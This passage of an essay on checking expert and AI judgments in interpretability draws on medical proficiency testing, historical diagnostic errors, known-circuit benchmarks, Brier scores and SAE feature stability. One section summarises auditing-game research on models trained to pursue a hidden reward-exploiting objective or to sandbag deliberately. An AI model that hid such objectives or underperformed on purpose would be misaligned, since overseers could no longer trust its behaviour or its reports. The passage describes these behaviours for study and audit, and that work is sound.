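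Other certified readers seem to have erred in the opposite direction. PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Expert Testimony Doubted* (2004) summarises a study of 492 X-rays from asbestos lawsuits. Doctors working for the plaintiffs' lawyers had found possible asbestos damage in 95.9% of them. Six independent doctors read the same X-rays and found abnormalities in 4.5%. Both groups were B Readers, according to AuntMinnie's *The back story on asbestos x-ray B readers*. The 95.9% alone tells us little, because lawyers have little reason to submit X-rays that their own experts consider normal. It is much harder to explain why the independent doctors found so few abnormalities, although other doctors criticised the study's design and conclusions in letters to the journal.

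The readers in these cases may still have been skilled, because a doctor can apply the panel's threshold during a six-hour examination and a different one for the next four years. Attfield and Petsonk (2004), in *Proficiency, Procedures, and "B" Readers' Classifications of Radiographs for Pneumoconiosis*, note that the examination tests a doctor at a single point in time and doesn't monitor everyday work. They also stress that these classifications have no gold standard, so even a perfect score only means agreement with experts.

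For research, Attfield and Petsonk recommend panels of several readers who know neither the workers' exposure to dust nor one another's answers. Regular checks have limited benefit. Britain's National Coal Board had its readers classify special batches of X-rays repeatedly for many years, and consistent differences remained even among very experienced readers.

Researchers who rate features from an SAE that their own team built also have an interest in the answer, though a smaller one. Features with known answers, hidden in the ordinary batches like any other control, would show whether these researchers become more lenient when their own method is at stake, which an examination at the start of a project wouldn't reveal.

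### Testing people who screen cervical smears

Tests are much more frequent for people in the United States who look for signs of cervical cancer. In a Pap smear, a doctor takes cells from the cervix and places them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist usually screens the slide under a microscope, and a pathologist then interprets it. Federal regulations (eCFR) require both to pass a test every year. They have two hours to examine ten slides and need a score of at least 90%.

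Anyone who fails takes another ten-slide test. After a second failure, the laboratory must provide extra training and have someone else recheck all the person's slides until they pass a 20-slide test. Anyone who fails that test must stop examining smears immediately and may return only after completing at least 35 hours of further education and passing another 20-slide test.

The right answers have a firmer basis than those for X-rays. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations* requires at least three pathologists to agree unanimously on every slide, and a tissue biopsy to confirm every lesion that is cancerous or could become so. A correct answer earns 10 points, and some near misses earn 5. Calling a high-grade lesion (advanced precancer or cancer) normal loses 5 points. A person who makes this mistake but gets everything else right fails with a score of 9 × 10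 − 5 = 85.

Congress had asked for such tests in 1988, but they began nationwide only in 2005. In the first year, 91% of 12,831 people passed on their first attempt, according to *National Cytology Proficiency Test Results* from CMS, the federal agency in charge of the tests. Among the 468 pathologists who worked without a cytotechnologist, only 67% passed. They may have been less skilled, but the comparison is not quite fair because pathologists who normally work with a cytotechnologist are allowed to take the test on slides that one has already screened.

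CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics* show that the overall pass rate reached 97% within a few years and was still 97% in 2025. Some people probably became better at reading smears. Others may have got used to the test or given up the work. We can't tell from the pass rates how much each of these contributed.

With ten slides, luck also has a large effect on who passes. If every wrong answer scores zero, one mistake is allowed. Someone who is right on 95% of slides in the long run will then fail about 9% of the time, while someone who is right on only 85% will pass 54% of the time. With 20 slides and two mistakes allowed, the weaker person's chance of passing falls to 40%. In 2009, CMS proposed switching to 20 slides every two years, according to XIFIN's *Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2009), but the rules still specify ten slides every year.

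The professional societies objected to almost every part of the scheme. In *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (2006), their joint body, the Cytopathology Education and Technology Consortium, argued that the test is unlike daily work. In most laboratories, people who are unsure about a slide can ask a colleague, and many use computers to find suspicious cells, but during the test they work alone. The consortium wanted to test whole laboratories and to lengthen the interval between tests to five years, because it saw no evidence that skill declines within a year.

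It also argued that agreement among three pathologists doesn't make a slide suitable for a test. In one workshop, between 92% and 94% of participants recognised each of two slides with low-grade lesions, but only 67% recognised a third. A person's result could therefore depend on which slides they got. The consortium wanted to try every slide on many practitioners and keep only those that a large majority read correctly.

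The societies represent the people who have to take the test, so they had an interest in making it easier, but their point about unequal slides is sound. Trying slides out first is a good way to measure their difficulty, but discarding the difficult ones would be risky. If a biopsy confirms a lesion that a third of practitioners miss, the slide may be the kind they need to practise on. Test makers could keep such slides and give every candidate an equally difficult set.

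Researchers can measure whether the test reflects daily work. Keenlyside, Collins and colleagues (1999), in *Do proficiency test results correlate with the work performance of screeners*, re-examined smears from 40,245 women that 81 screeners had already examined at work. They ranked the screeners by their performance on these smears and compared the ranking with the screeners' test results. The correlation was 0.24, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

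This link is weak, but the true one is probably stronger, because a ten-slide score is imprecise and each screener's work contained only about 45 abnormal smears on average. A long series of good results also doesn't rule out mistakes. In a British scheme described in *Evaluation of proficiency testing as a method of assessing competence*, seven people who had passed six rounds missed an abnormal smear in the seventh, even though they knew it was a test.

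### Networks with known circuits

Pathologists can check their reading of a smear against a biopsy. Interpretability researchers rarely have an equivalent check for an ordinary model, but they can build networks whose workings they already know. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a program that builds such networks automatically. The user writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to transformer components, and Tracr converts it into the weights of a transformer that carries out those operations.

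One such program works out what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "c x a", it should output 0, 1/2 and 1/3. A multilayer perceptron first marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, which gives 0, 1, 0. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position. Anyone who studies the network can compare their explanation with the program.

Networks made by Tracr have unusually tidy weights, so methods that work on them may fail on trained networks. InterpBench, by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, provides more realistic test cases. For each Tracr network, the researchers train a second network to do the same task with the same circuit of components. During training, they replace a component's activations on one input with its activations on another, in both networks, and adjust the second network so that its output changes as the first one's does. They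 also penalise the second network if components outside the circuit affect its output. Its weights and activations end up resembling those of normally trained networks, but the circuit is still known.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses InterpBench to build AgenticInterpBench, which tests whether an observer can explain a circuit. It contains 84 circuits with 163 components. The researchers traced each component back to its line in the program and recorded one of five roles and a short description for it. They left out a well-known GPT-2 circuit because AI models might have read about it, and the same precaution would make sense with human candidates.

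The observers in the study were AI agents. Each agent examined a component, proposed what it did, wrote and ran an experiment to test the idea, and tried again if the result contradicted it. The best agent on component roles, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 79% right. The best on the whole-circuit task, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 83%. The agents' written descriptions of components were weaker, and the best agent averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

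The 79% is less impressive than it looks, because an observer could score 64% without examining any of the components. Two of the roles occur only in attention heads and the other three only in multilayer perceptrons, so choosing the most common role for each kind of component would get 104 of the 163 right. Test makers should publish such a baseline with every result.

Observers can also get the task right without looking inside the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without imposing their procedure. It identified as many tasks as their own agent did with the same model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the network and worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs. A test of interpretability skill therefore needs questions that observers can't answer from behaviour alone, such as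 which component marks the letter x.

Two graduate students compared a sample of the agents' explanations with the correct answers and judged whether each one matched. They agreed almost perfectly with each other, with a kappa of 0.83 for the descriptions of components and 0.96 for the tasks. When they judged whether an agent's planned experiment would test its hypothesis, kappa was only 0.37. They had no answer key for the experiments, so they had to rely on their own judgment, as researchers usually do.

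One example shows why this was harder. An agent correctly explained that the attention head in the x-counting network calculates a running fraction, but added that the head pays more attention to the x's. That can't be right, because it would make the fraction too high. If the x in "c x a" had twice the weight of the other letters, the last output would be 1/2 instead of 1/3. The agent planned to ablate the head and see whether the fraction changed. This would show that the head matters, but not whether it favours the x's, because the fraction would change either way.

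### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Planted circuits are small, and the observer knows where to look. In an auditing game, one group plants something in a model and another tries to find it. This is closer to the situation that worries AI safety researchers, in which a large model may have a harmful goal that nobody has noticed.

The best-known game appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a language model on information about supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited errors that were described in its training data but that it hadn't been trained to exploit. Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained.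 Three found the objective.

The successful teams used SAEs, but they also questioned the model and searched its training data. The fourth team had no access to the weights or the training data. The result shows that a planted objective can be found with enough access, but not how much interpretability contributed. Since the only model in the game had a hidden objective, the game couldn't measure how often a team would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

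In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and others, one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly under certain conditions and some of which did not. The other team could not reliably tell them apart. Training a model on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved the models that had not been underperforming on purpose, which made them look as if they had.

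*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, provides 56 models that cover 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and uses an AI agent as the investigator. The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. An investigator's score therefore partly depends on the method of planting, and a test that uses only one method could give a very misleading impression of the investigator's skill.

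### From planted cases to ordinary models

Khan and colleagues provide some direct evidence on whether skill carries over. They also tried three agents on a circuit that Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. Three people rated the agents' descriptions of its ten components:

| Agent based on | Planted circuits: average description score | Llama: correct | Llama: partly correct | Llama: wrong |
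|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude and Gemini did equally well on the planted circuits, but their performance differed widely on the ordinary one. The planted circuits couldn't have revealed this difference, because every component in them has a function. In the Llama circuit, Khan and colleagues deliberately kept four components that make little difference to the answer when removed, although some of them carry signals related to it. Gemini often took such signals as proof that a component mattered. A planted test should include components that make little difference, for the same reason that a reference set should include cases with no pattern.

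This is only one circuit, and its answers are less certain than the planted ones because the researchers inferred the components' roles from their own experiments. But it still shows that a high score on planted cases doesn't guarantee good judgment elsewhere. A low score is probably more informative, since there is little reason to trust someone with a large model if they can't explain a two-component circuit in a small network.

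### Scoring confidence

A test with known answers can also show whether observers know how reliable they are. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The observer states a probability, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all predictions, so lower is better.

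Suppose a judge says she is 90% sure of each of ten answers and gets seven right. Each right answer scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each wrong one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is

(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25

If she had said 70% each time, she would have scored (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Because she was overconfident, she scored 0.25, the same as someone who says 50% every time.

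If a judge always states the same probability p and is right a share r of the time, the score is

r(1 − r) + (p − r)²

Only the last part depends on what the judge says, and it is smallest when p equals r. Judges therefore can't improve their expected score by overstating or understating their confidence, which makes the score a fair way to reward them.

A judge also scores better by knowing which answers to doubt. The invented observers Anna and Carla both got 68 of 100 features right. Anna said she was 90% sure every time and scores 0.27, but would have scored 0.22 if she had said 68%. Carla does better, at 0.17, because she was much less sure about the half of the features where she made most of her mistakes.

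Ten answers are too few to show that someone is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated judge who is 90% sure of each of ten answers will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance. With 40 answers, the chance of getting 28 or fewer right is less than 0.1%.

### Predicting the result of an ablation

Researchers can also score their confidence on ordinary models, because they can predict an experiment's result without knowing everything about the model. Before ablating feature 9,214, a researcher could write, "After a sentence about a late train, the probability that the model apologises will fall by at least a quarter. I am 80% sure." They then run the ablation and score the prediction. To make the prediction falsifiable, the researcher has to specify the texts, the measurement and the size of the change in advance.

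A failed prediction can be the most useful part of the exercise. In the Llama circuit, the Claude-based agent expected that ablating one attention head would make the model much worse at addition, because the head seemed to carry the third number to the end of the sum. The ablation had no effect. The agent then proposed that the head was a backup and correctly predicted that removing it would matter only if two other heads were also missing. Someone who had seen only the attention pattern would probably have kept the first explanation.

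Researchers should compare their scores with a simple baseline. If only one ablation in five has a noticeable effect, a person who knows nothing about individual features can say 20% every time and score 0.16. A researcher who also scores 0.16 has shown no insight into particular features. It would also help to include features the researcher expects to do nothing, since people prefer to ablate the ones they find interesting. Even an excellent score wouldn't prove the labels are right, because two different labels can predict the same result.

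Training seems to improve forecasts, at least a little. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues analysed four years of tournaments in which volunteers predicted world events. The organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to take a course of less than an hour on reasoning with probabilities. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than the untrained forecasters'. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.25 to about 0.23, which is small but worthwhile for so little training.

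Calibration training on one task may not improve calibration on another. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after every session. The participants' calibration improved considerably, mostly after the first round of feedback, which accounted for nearly all of the gain. But the improvement carried over only modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others.

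Interpretability researchers would do better to practise on ablations than on general knowledge or world events. A team could ask everyone to predict the results of 40 ablations, show them how they scored, and then ask for 40 more predictions on a different model. If scores improve on the first model but not on the second, people have learned about the first model without becoming better judges in general.

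## How mistaken categories become fixed, and how they are revised

A test with known answers is unreliable if those answers are wrong. Researchers who plant a circuit know the answer because they built it, but most other answers come from earlier experts, who have sometimes shared a mistake for decades. Doctors irradiated babies to shrink glands that were a normal size, biologists counted two too many human chromosomes, and neurologists mistook a common brain wave for a sign of epilepsy. These mistakes became fixed in different ways.

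### A norm taken from sick children

In the early twentieth century, many doctors believed that a condition called status lymphaticus made some infants liable to die suddenly, and that an enlarged thymus, a gland in the chest, was a sign of it. *Ignored Disease or Diagnostic Dustbin?*, which draws on research by the historian Ann Dally, describes how doctors based their idea of the gland's normal size on autopsies of children who had died in hospital. Illness had shrunk these children's glands, so healthy children's glands looked dangerously large. Operations to remove the thymus killed many patients. Other doctors shrank it with radiation, which researchers later linked to high rates of cancer.

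Invented figures show how large such an error can be. Suppose the thymus weighs 10 grams on average in the hospital autopsies, with a standard deviation of 3, and doctors call anything above 16 grams enlarged. If it weighs 20 grams on average in healthy infants, with a standard deviation of 4, then 84% of healthy infants have an "enlarged" thymus. Weighing the glands more carefully wouldn't correct this, and a larger sample of hospital autopsies would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong norm.

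A committee of Britain's Medical Research Council concluded in 1931 that status lymphaticus did not exist, but the theory still had supporters in the 1940s.

Interpretability researchers risk the same error in the other direction. They learn what a good feature looks like mostly from published examples, and people publish the striking ones. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, chose their four features because they were easy to interpret. Next to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, an ordinary feature with unclear boundaries may look like a failure of the SAE. A team that wants to know what features are normally like should examine a random sample of them.

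### Forty-eight chromosomes

In the late nineteenth century, estimates of the number of chromosomes in a human cell ranged from 16 to 38. *History and evolution of cytogenetics* recounts how biologists then settled on 48. In 1912 Hans de Winiwarter counted 47 in men and 48 in women. Theophilus Painter found the Y chromosome, which de Winiwarter had missed, and concluded that both sexes have 48, although he noted in 1923 that he could see only 46 in his clearest cells. At least 40 more studies reported 48 before Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan showed in 1956 that the number is 46.

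In thin slices of tissue, chromosomes were hard to count because they lay in a crowded clump, where one could hide another or look like two. But poor material alone should have produced counts scattered around the true number, 46. Tao-Chiuh Hsu's counts from 1952, reported in *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation*, clustered at 48 instead. He found 48 chromosomes in all four of his skin cells and in 91 of 124 spleen cells, and 46 in only 11 spleen cells. So many identical wrong counts suggest that the accepted number, 48, had influenced how he read the doubtful cells.

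This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose that a single count of the chromosomes in a crowded cell gives 48 only 20% of the time. An observer who expects 48 accepts it at once, but recounts up to three times after any other number, stopping if 48 appears. The chance of getting 48 at least once in four counts is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%, so the observer records most cells as 48, and forty laboratories that work this way will all confirm one another's result.

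Some people counted correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Tjio and Levan mentioned colleagues who had given up a study of human liver cells because they kept counting 46 chromosomes and couldn't find the other two.

People who rate features can make the same mistake if they read more examples only when the accepted label doesn't seem to fit. With enough examples, they will usually find a few that do fit it. They can avoid this by setting the number of examples in advance.

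### A common brain wave becomes a disease

In 1951 Frederic and Erna Gibbs, whose atlas had taught many doctors to read EEGs, described short bursts of waves at 14 or 6 per second in young people with a history of seizures. The title of their article attributed the waves to "thalamic and hypothalamic epilepsy", named after two structures deep in the brain. Other doctors began to find the pattern in patients with many different complaints, and the review *6 and 14 Hz Positive Spikes on Scalp Electroencephalogram* (2018) lists rage, violence, headaches, dizziness and stomach trouble among them. *On So-Called "Thalamic and Hypothalamic Epilepsy"* (Naoi, Shinozaki and Hirosawa, 1958), from Japan, describes six patients aged 10 to 17, including one with a tic, one with narcolepsy and one with obsessive symptoms.

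*The wondrous eyes of a new technology* (Schirmann, 2014) describes studies from the 1940s that found abnormal EEGs in about half of the people whom psychiatrists called psychopathic. Such reports were plausible at the time because researchers hoped that the EEG would explain bad behaviour. But when some researchers tightened their criteria for an abnormal EEG and for psychopathy, the difference between psychopaths and controls became negligible.

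Doctors can't learn what a pattern means from a series of patients chosen for having it. They also needed to know how often healthy teenagers have it. StatPearls' *EEG Benign Variants*, a medical reference article, now puts the figure at 20 to 60% of the normal population, mostly adolescents. According to the 2018 review, the figure is much lower, 0.5 to 6% of children who have an EEG for any reason, and the results depend on the children's age, whether they fall asleep and how the electrodes are connected. Suppose 40% of both healthy and troubled teenagers have the pattern. A clinic that sees 100 troubled teenagers will find it in about 40, and the doctors will believe they have found a cause.

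Studies of healthy volunteers showed doctors that the pattern was common, and electrodes inside the brain later showed where it comes from. *The Hippocampal Barque* (Kokkinos, Richardson and Urban, 2020) describes bursts of activity in the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, that occur at exactly the same moments as the waves on the scalp. Nobody puts such electrodes into healthy people, so all the recordings come from patients being considered for epilepsy surgery. The researchers therefore relied on patients whose seizures began elsewhere in the brain. The bursts also appeared in these patients' healthy hippocampal tissue, so they are probably normal. The pattern can still be meaningful, and the 2018 review advises doctors to check the liver when it appears in a patient with impaired consciousness.

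"Harmless" can become a fixed label too. Doctors once linked another pattern, small sharp spikes during sleep, with seizures. Many later decided the spikes were harmless and called them "benign epileptiform transients of sleep", and a 1991 study also concluded that they were probably normal. Yet *Simultaneous invasive and non-invasive recordings in humans* cites two independent groups who found these spikes mainly in the area where patients' seizures start. If that holds up, the new name will be wrong, but "small sharp spikes" will still describe what a reader sees. "14 and 6 per second" has likewise outlived "thalamic and hypothalamic epilepsy". A feature's label should also begin with what activates the feature, with any theory about its purpose kept in a separate, editable field.

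### Published labels as answer keys

Interpretability has no error as old as these, but researchers already use published labels to grade new work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could explain circuits as well as human experts, and came to question the experts' answers.

They took six circuits from published studies, each with 8 to 64 components. The best-known circuit, in GPT-2 Small, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Others predict the last letter of an acronym or track which object is in which box. The original researchers had sorted each circuit's components into two to seven groups and described what each group does. In the Mary and John circuit, for example, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence.

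The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, examined one component at a time. It could check where an attention head attends and which words the component's output favours, and it could patch in activations from other sentences. In each round it studied the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose new experiments. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions, and GPT-5 matched each description to one of the published ones. A match with the right group counted as correct.

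By this measure the agent did fairly well, though it rarely reproduced the published account completely. A much simpler system, in which Claude read one fixed set of results and answered immediately, did about as well. The comparison didn't measure whether a system tested its ideas on new sentences, which only the agent could do.

Part of the success may have come from memory. When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the Mary and John circuit, without giving it any experimental results, it listed the groups of heads, their functions and the individual head numbers. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered the circuit. Nobody would have noticed Claude's recall from the agent's ordinary work, because the agent never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly used its own wording, and still made mistakes. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude guessed a similar mechanism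 from the task alone, without recalling the study.

To test how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy on the Mary and John circuit hardly changed until scrambled results made up about 70% of the mixture, and then it fell sharply. Claude knew the number of the head it was examining, so scrambling the evidence would have made no difference if it had only been reciting the published answer. Memory could still have helped in subtler ways, because an observer who knows that a circuit contains only six kinds of head needs far less evidence to choose among them.

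The published answers also had problems. A study of the same task in another model, Pythia-160M, had described head 6 in layer 2 as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, and the disagreement with the answer key counted against the agent. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

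The label has some basis, since 42% is well above the 5% expected if the head chose at random among 20 earlier tokens. The original researchers had also studied the head in one kind of sentence, where it may behave more regularly. But "previous-token head" sounds like it describes the head's behaviour everywhere, and a student who learns the label from a list of heads can't discover the 42% figure. The description "attends most to the previous token in 42% of 150 general texts" is clumsier but much more useful because it includes that figure.

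Similar doubts arose about 40 heads in the object-tracking circuit. The original study had labelled them "value fetchers" because they supposedly retrieve the right object, but on 500 examples, some of them often attended elsewhere or favoured a wrong object.

Errors of this kind can now spread through both people and AI models. People learn the published circuits from papers and from courses such as ARENA, which has an exercise on the Mary and John circuit. AI models learn them from training data, and researchers then use those models to examine and judge new circuits. When a model's judgment matches the published label, the model may only be repeating what it learned in training, much as 40 studies confirmed the mistaken count of 48 human chromosomes.

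Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a check that doesn't use anyone's labels. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The change caused by a swap can thus serve as a distance between two heads, and a good group should contain heads that are close together. The silhouette score measures this. If a is a head's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, then

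silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score of 1 means the groups are perfectly separate, and 0 means heads are no closer to their own group than to the next closest group. For the five circuits tested, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07, and the published groups between 0.02 and 0.21.

The experts' groups are clearly better than random ones, but a score of 0.02 for a circuit that names the colours of objects gives little support to the published division. The measure is also limited because heads in different layers receive different inputs, so swapping two of them might disrupt the model even if they do the same job. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept. Its advantage is that, like the electrodes in the hippocampus, it doesn't depend on what earlier observers believed.

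### Do SAEs find natural units?

Even if the label on an SAE feature is right, it is unclear whether the feature is a natural unit. The features in an SAE depend on how researchers train it, whereas humans have 46 chromosomes however anyone counts them.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For one part of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% of the features in one SAE had a close counterpart in another. SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty were more stable across seeds than those that allow a fixed number of active features.

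Low overlap between SAEs doesn't prove that their features are arbitrary, because the model may have far more real features than one SAE can hold, and each SAE may find a different selection. If every real feature had the same chance of being found, a 30% overlap between SAEs with 131,000 features each would imply a pool of about 131,000 / 0.3 = 437,000. The features missing from one SAE would then be real, and the mistake would be to treat that SAE as a complete list.

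Results on dictionary size are harder to explain this way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) moved features from large SAEs into smaller ones. Some features added information that the smaller SAE lacked, while others replaced features it already had. The researchers also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and it broke many features down into simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A larger SAE therefore captures new information but also combines existing features in new ways, and no size is obviously right.

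Feature absorption is a third difficulty. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may fail to activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word activates instead. The general feature then means "starts with S, except for short", a category nobody would choose. The same thing may have happened to the feature in DECODE that responded to words beginning with "sta" but not to "state". *C2R* reports that earlier research found absorption in hundreds of SAEs.

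The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose reconstructing the activations for "short" takes a strength of 3 from a "starts with S" feature and 4 from a feature for everything else about the word, and the two directions are at right angles. The penalty adds up the strengths, so using both features gives 3 + 4 = 7. A single feature pointing in the combined direction can reconstruct the same activations with a strength of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Training therefore favours the single feature, and "starts with S" does not activate on "short". Limiting the number of active features in an SAE also encourages absorption, because the combined feature replaces two features with one.

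Jin and colleagues proposed an additional penalty, calculated over many texts at once, for two features with similar directions that share one concept. They proved that it discourages absorption under a condition that held for 88% of the 4,555 pairs they checked. But the penalty also reflects their preference about how to divide concepts. They regard splitting "mathematics" into "algebra" and "geometry" as a defect, whereas someone who studies how a model solves equations might want that split.

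Defenders of SAEs can reply that a category doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Paulo and Belrose themselves describe SAE features as a practical way of dividing up a model's activity, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Other fields also use categories that could have been drawn differently. The ILO calls its twelve steps of profusion arbitrary, yet they are related to miners' death rates. Researchers in a young field also can't wait for perfect categories, since people find a category's flaws mainly by using it.

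This reply is convincing for many purposes, but it limits what researchers can conclude. A feature that reliably detects late trains is still a good detector if another SAE would have divided the topic differently. But a claim that a model has no feature for deception is unsafe, because an SAE trained with another seed might have produced one. Counts also depend on the SAE, so "the model has 12 features for delays" describes one SAE rather than the model. Researchers can check whether a conclusion depends on the choice of SAE by repeating the analysis with others. If ablating the nearest counterpart of feature 9,214 makes apologies less likely in SAEs with three different seeds and two sizes, the finding probably doesn't depend on how one SAE divided the model's activity into features.

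### How categories change

Correcting the human chromosome count took better techniques, not another round of counting. *The reversal of human phylogeny* credits Tjio and Levan's result to three of them. Cultures supplied single dividing cells instead of slices of tissue. The drug colchicine stopped the cells mid-division and made the chromosomes more compact. A dilute salt solution swelled the cells, spreading the chromosomes apart. The pictures were so clear that other people could count for themselves, and Charles Ford and John Hamerton soon confirmed the result in a different tissue.

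A better technique corrects a mistake only if researchers are willing to believe what it shows. Hsu discovered the effect of the salt solution by accident, during the same studies that led him to report 48 human chromosomes. Similarly, a display that shows longer texts, or examples from every level of activation, could reveal that a feature's old label is wrong, but only if raters examine the feature without seeing that label.

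Sleep researchers merged two of their categories because nobody had found a biological difference at the boundary between them. Under rules from 1968, a technician divided the night into short periods, usually of 30 seconds, and assigned each one a stage. A period was stage 3 if large slow waves filled 20 to 50% of it and stage 4 if they filled more. In 2007 the American Academy of Sleep Medicine combined the two stages into one, called N3.

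Danker-Hopfe and colleagues (2009) had recordings from 72 people scored under both sets of rules, and kappa rose only from 0.74 to 0.76. The merger removed one source of disagreement, but the Academy changed other rules at the same time, and agreement on the neighbouring stage, N2, fell. People who revise several rules at once can't easily tell which change helped.

Merging categories is easier than splitting them. A researcher can add up the minutes of sleep stages 3 and 4 in an old record, although the total won't exactly match N3 because the new rules also changed where the waves are measured. Dividing N3 into the old stages requires going back to the recording. EEG readers had to split a category when they divided a pattern of spikes and waves at 6 per second into two forms. According to StatPearls, the form that is strongest at the front of the head and appears during wakefulness can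 occur with epilepsy, while the fainter form at the back does not. An old report that mentions only "6 per second spike and wave" is now of little use because it doesn't specify which form was seen. Raters who aren't sure whether two kinds of feature belong together should therefore record them separately.

Pathologists have revised both the boundaries and the names of the categories in the Gleason system for grading prostate cancer. Donald Gleason introduced the system in the 1960s, with five patterns of tissue. The pathologist adds the numbers of the two most common patterns, so the score can run from 2 to 10. Over time pathologists almost stopped giving the lowest scores to biopsies. After consensus meetings in 2005 and 2014, they also moved certain gland shapes from pattern 3 to pattern 4, because patients with those shapes did worse than expected. By then 6 was in practice the lowest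 score, though a patient who heard "6 out of 10" would reasonably think it was in the middle. A score of 7 also covered both patients with mostly pattern 3 and those with mostly pattern 4, who do worse. Pathologists at the 2014 meeting therefore adopted five new groups, numbered 1 to 5, which separate the two kinds of 7.

### Comparing results across a revision

These changes were probably improvements, but they make old and new results hard to compare. Suppose that five patients have the following risks of dying from a disease, in percent, and that a new rule moves the patient with a risk of 20 into the high group:

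| | Low group | Average | High group | Average | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 10, 12, 20 | 14 | 30, 40 | 35 | 22.4 |
| New rule | 10, 12 | 11 | 20, 30, 40 | 30 | 22.4 |

When a patient moves from one group to another, the average risk falls in both groups if the patient's risk is above the old group's average and below the new group's, even though nobody's risk has changed. Alvan Feinstein and colleagues named this the Will Rogers phenomenon in 1985, after the comedian's joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

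A change in how pathologists grade prostate cancer can make survival appear to improve. Albertsen and colleagues (2005) had a pathologist reread biopsies from 1,858 Connecticut men diagnosed with prostate cancer between 1990 and 1992. The average Gleason score rose from 5.95 to 6.8. The death rate, adjusted for the mix of scores, was 2.08 per 100 men per year with the original scores and 1.50 with the new ones, an apparent improvement of 28%, although the men and their outcomes were the same. A hospital that compared its current patients with old records could have credited that improvement to a new treatment.

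Feature ratings can produce the same illusion. Suppose the labels of three "good fit" features predict activity correctly 95, 90 and 70% of the time, and those of two "loose fit" features 50 and 40%. A stricter rule moves the 70% feature into the "loose fit" category. Average accuracy then rises from 85 to 92.5% for good fits and from 45 to 53% for loose fits, while the average for all five stays at 69%. A team that changed its rules and its SAE in the same month could easily believe that the new SAE was better. Reporting the overall average alongside the category averages would expose the mistake.

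The share of features in each category needs a different correction, because it changes with the rule even if the features stay the same. Suppose raters called 60% of an old SAE's features interpretable, and 50% of a new one's under stricter rules. The team rereads 200 of the old features with the new rules. Of those that were interpretable before, 85% still are, and 5% of the others now qualify. Under the new rules, the old SAE's share is

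0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 53%

Seven of the ten points therefore come from the rules. The other three are within the margin of error from the rereading alone, about ±4 points, so there is no good evidence that the new SAE is worse.

### Keeping a catalogue open to correction

Every label should include the date, the version of the rules, the model, the layer and the SAE. An entry for feature 9,214 might read "delays; good/loose fit; rules of March 2026; 20 texts from five levels of strength". If the team later redefines "loose fit", readers can see which entries are out of date. The team should also keep the old versions, so that someone who relied on a label can check what it meant at the time.

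A catalogue should record disagreement about a label next to the label. Painter reported that his best cells showed 46 chromosomes, but people who looked up the number found only 48. If two of five raters thought that 9,214 stood for "changes to a schedule", the catalogue should show this on the same line as "delays". It should also include failed attempts, such as an ablation that had no effect. The biologists who abandoned their work on liver cells had the right chromosome count, but nobody could look it up.

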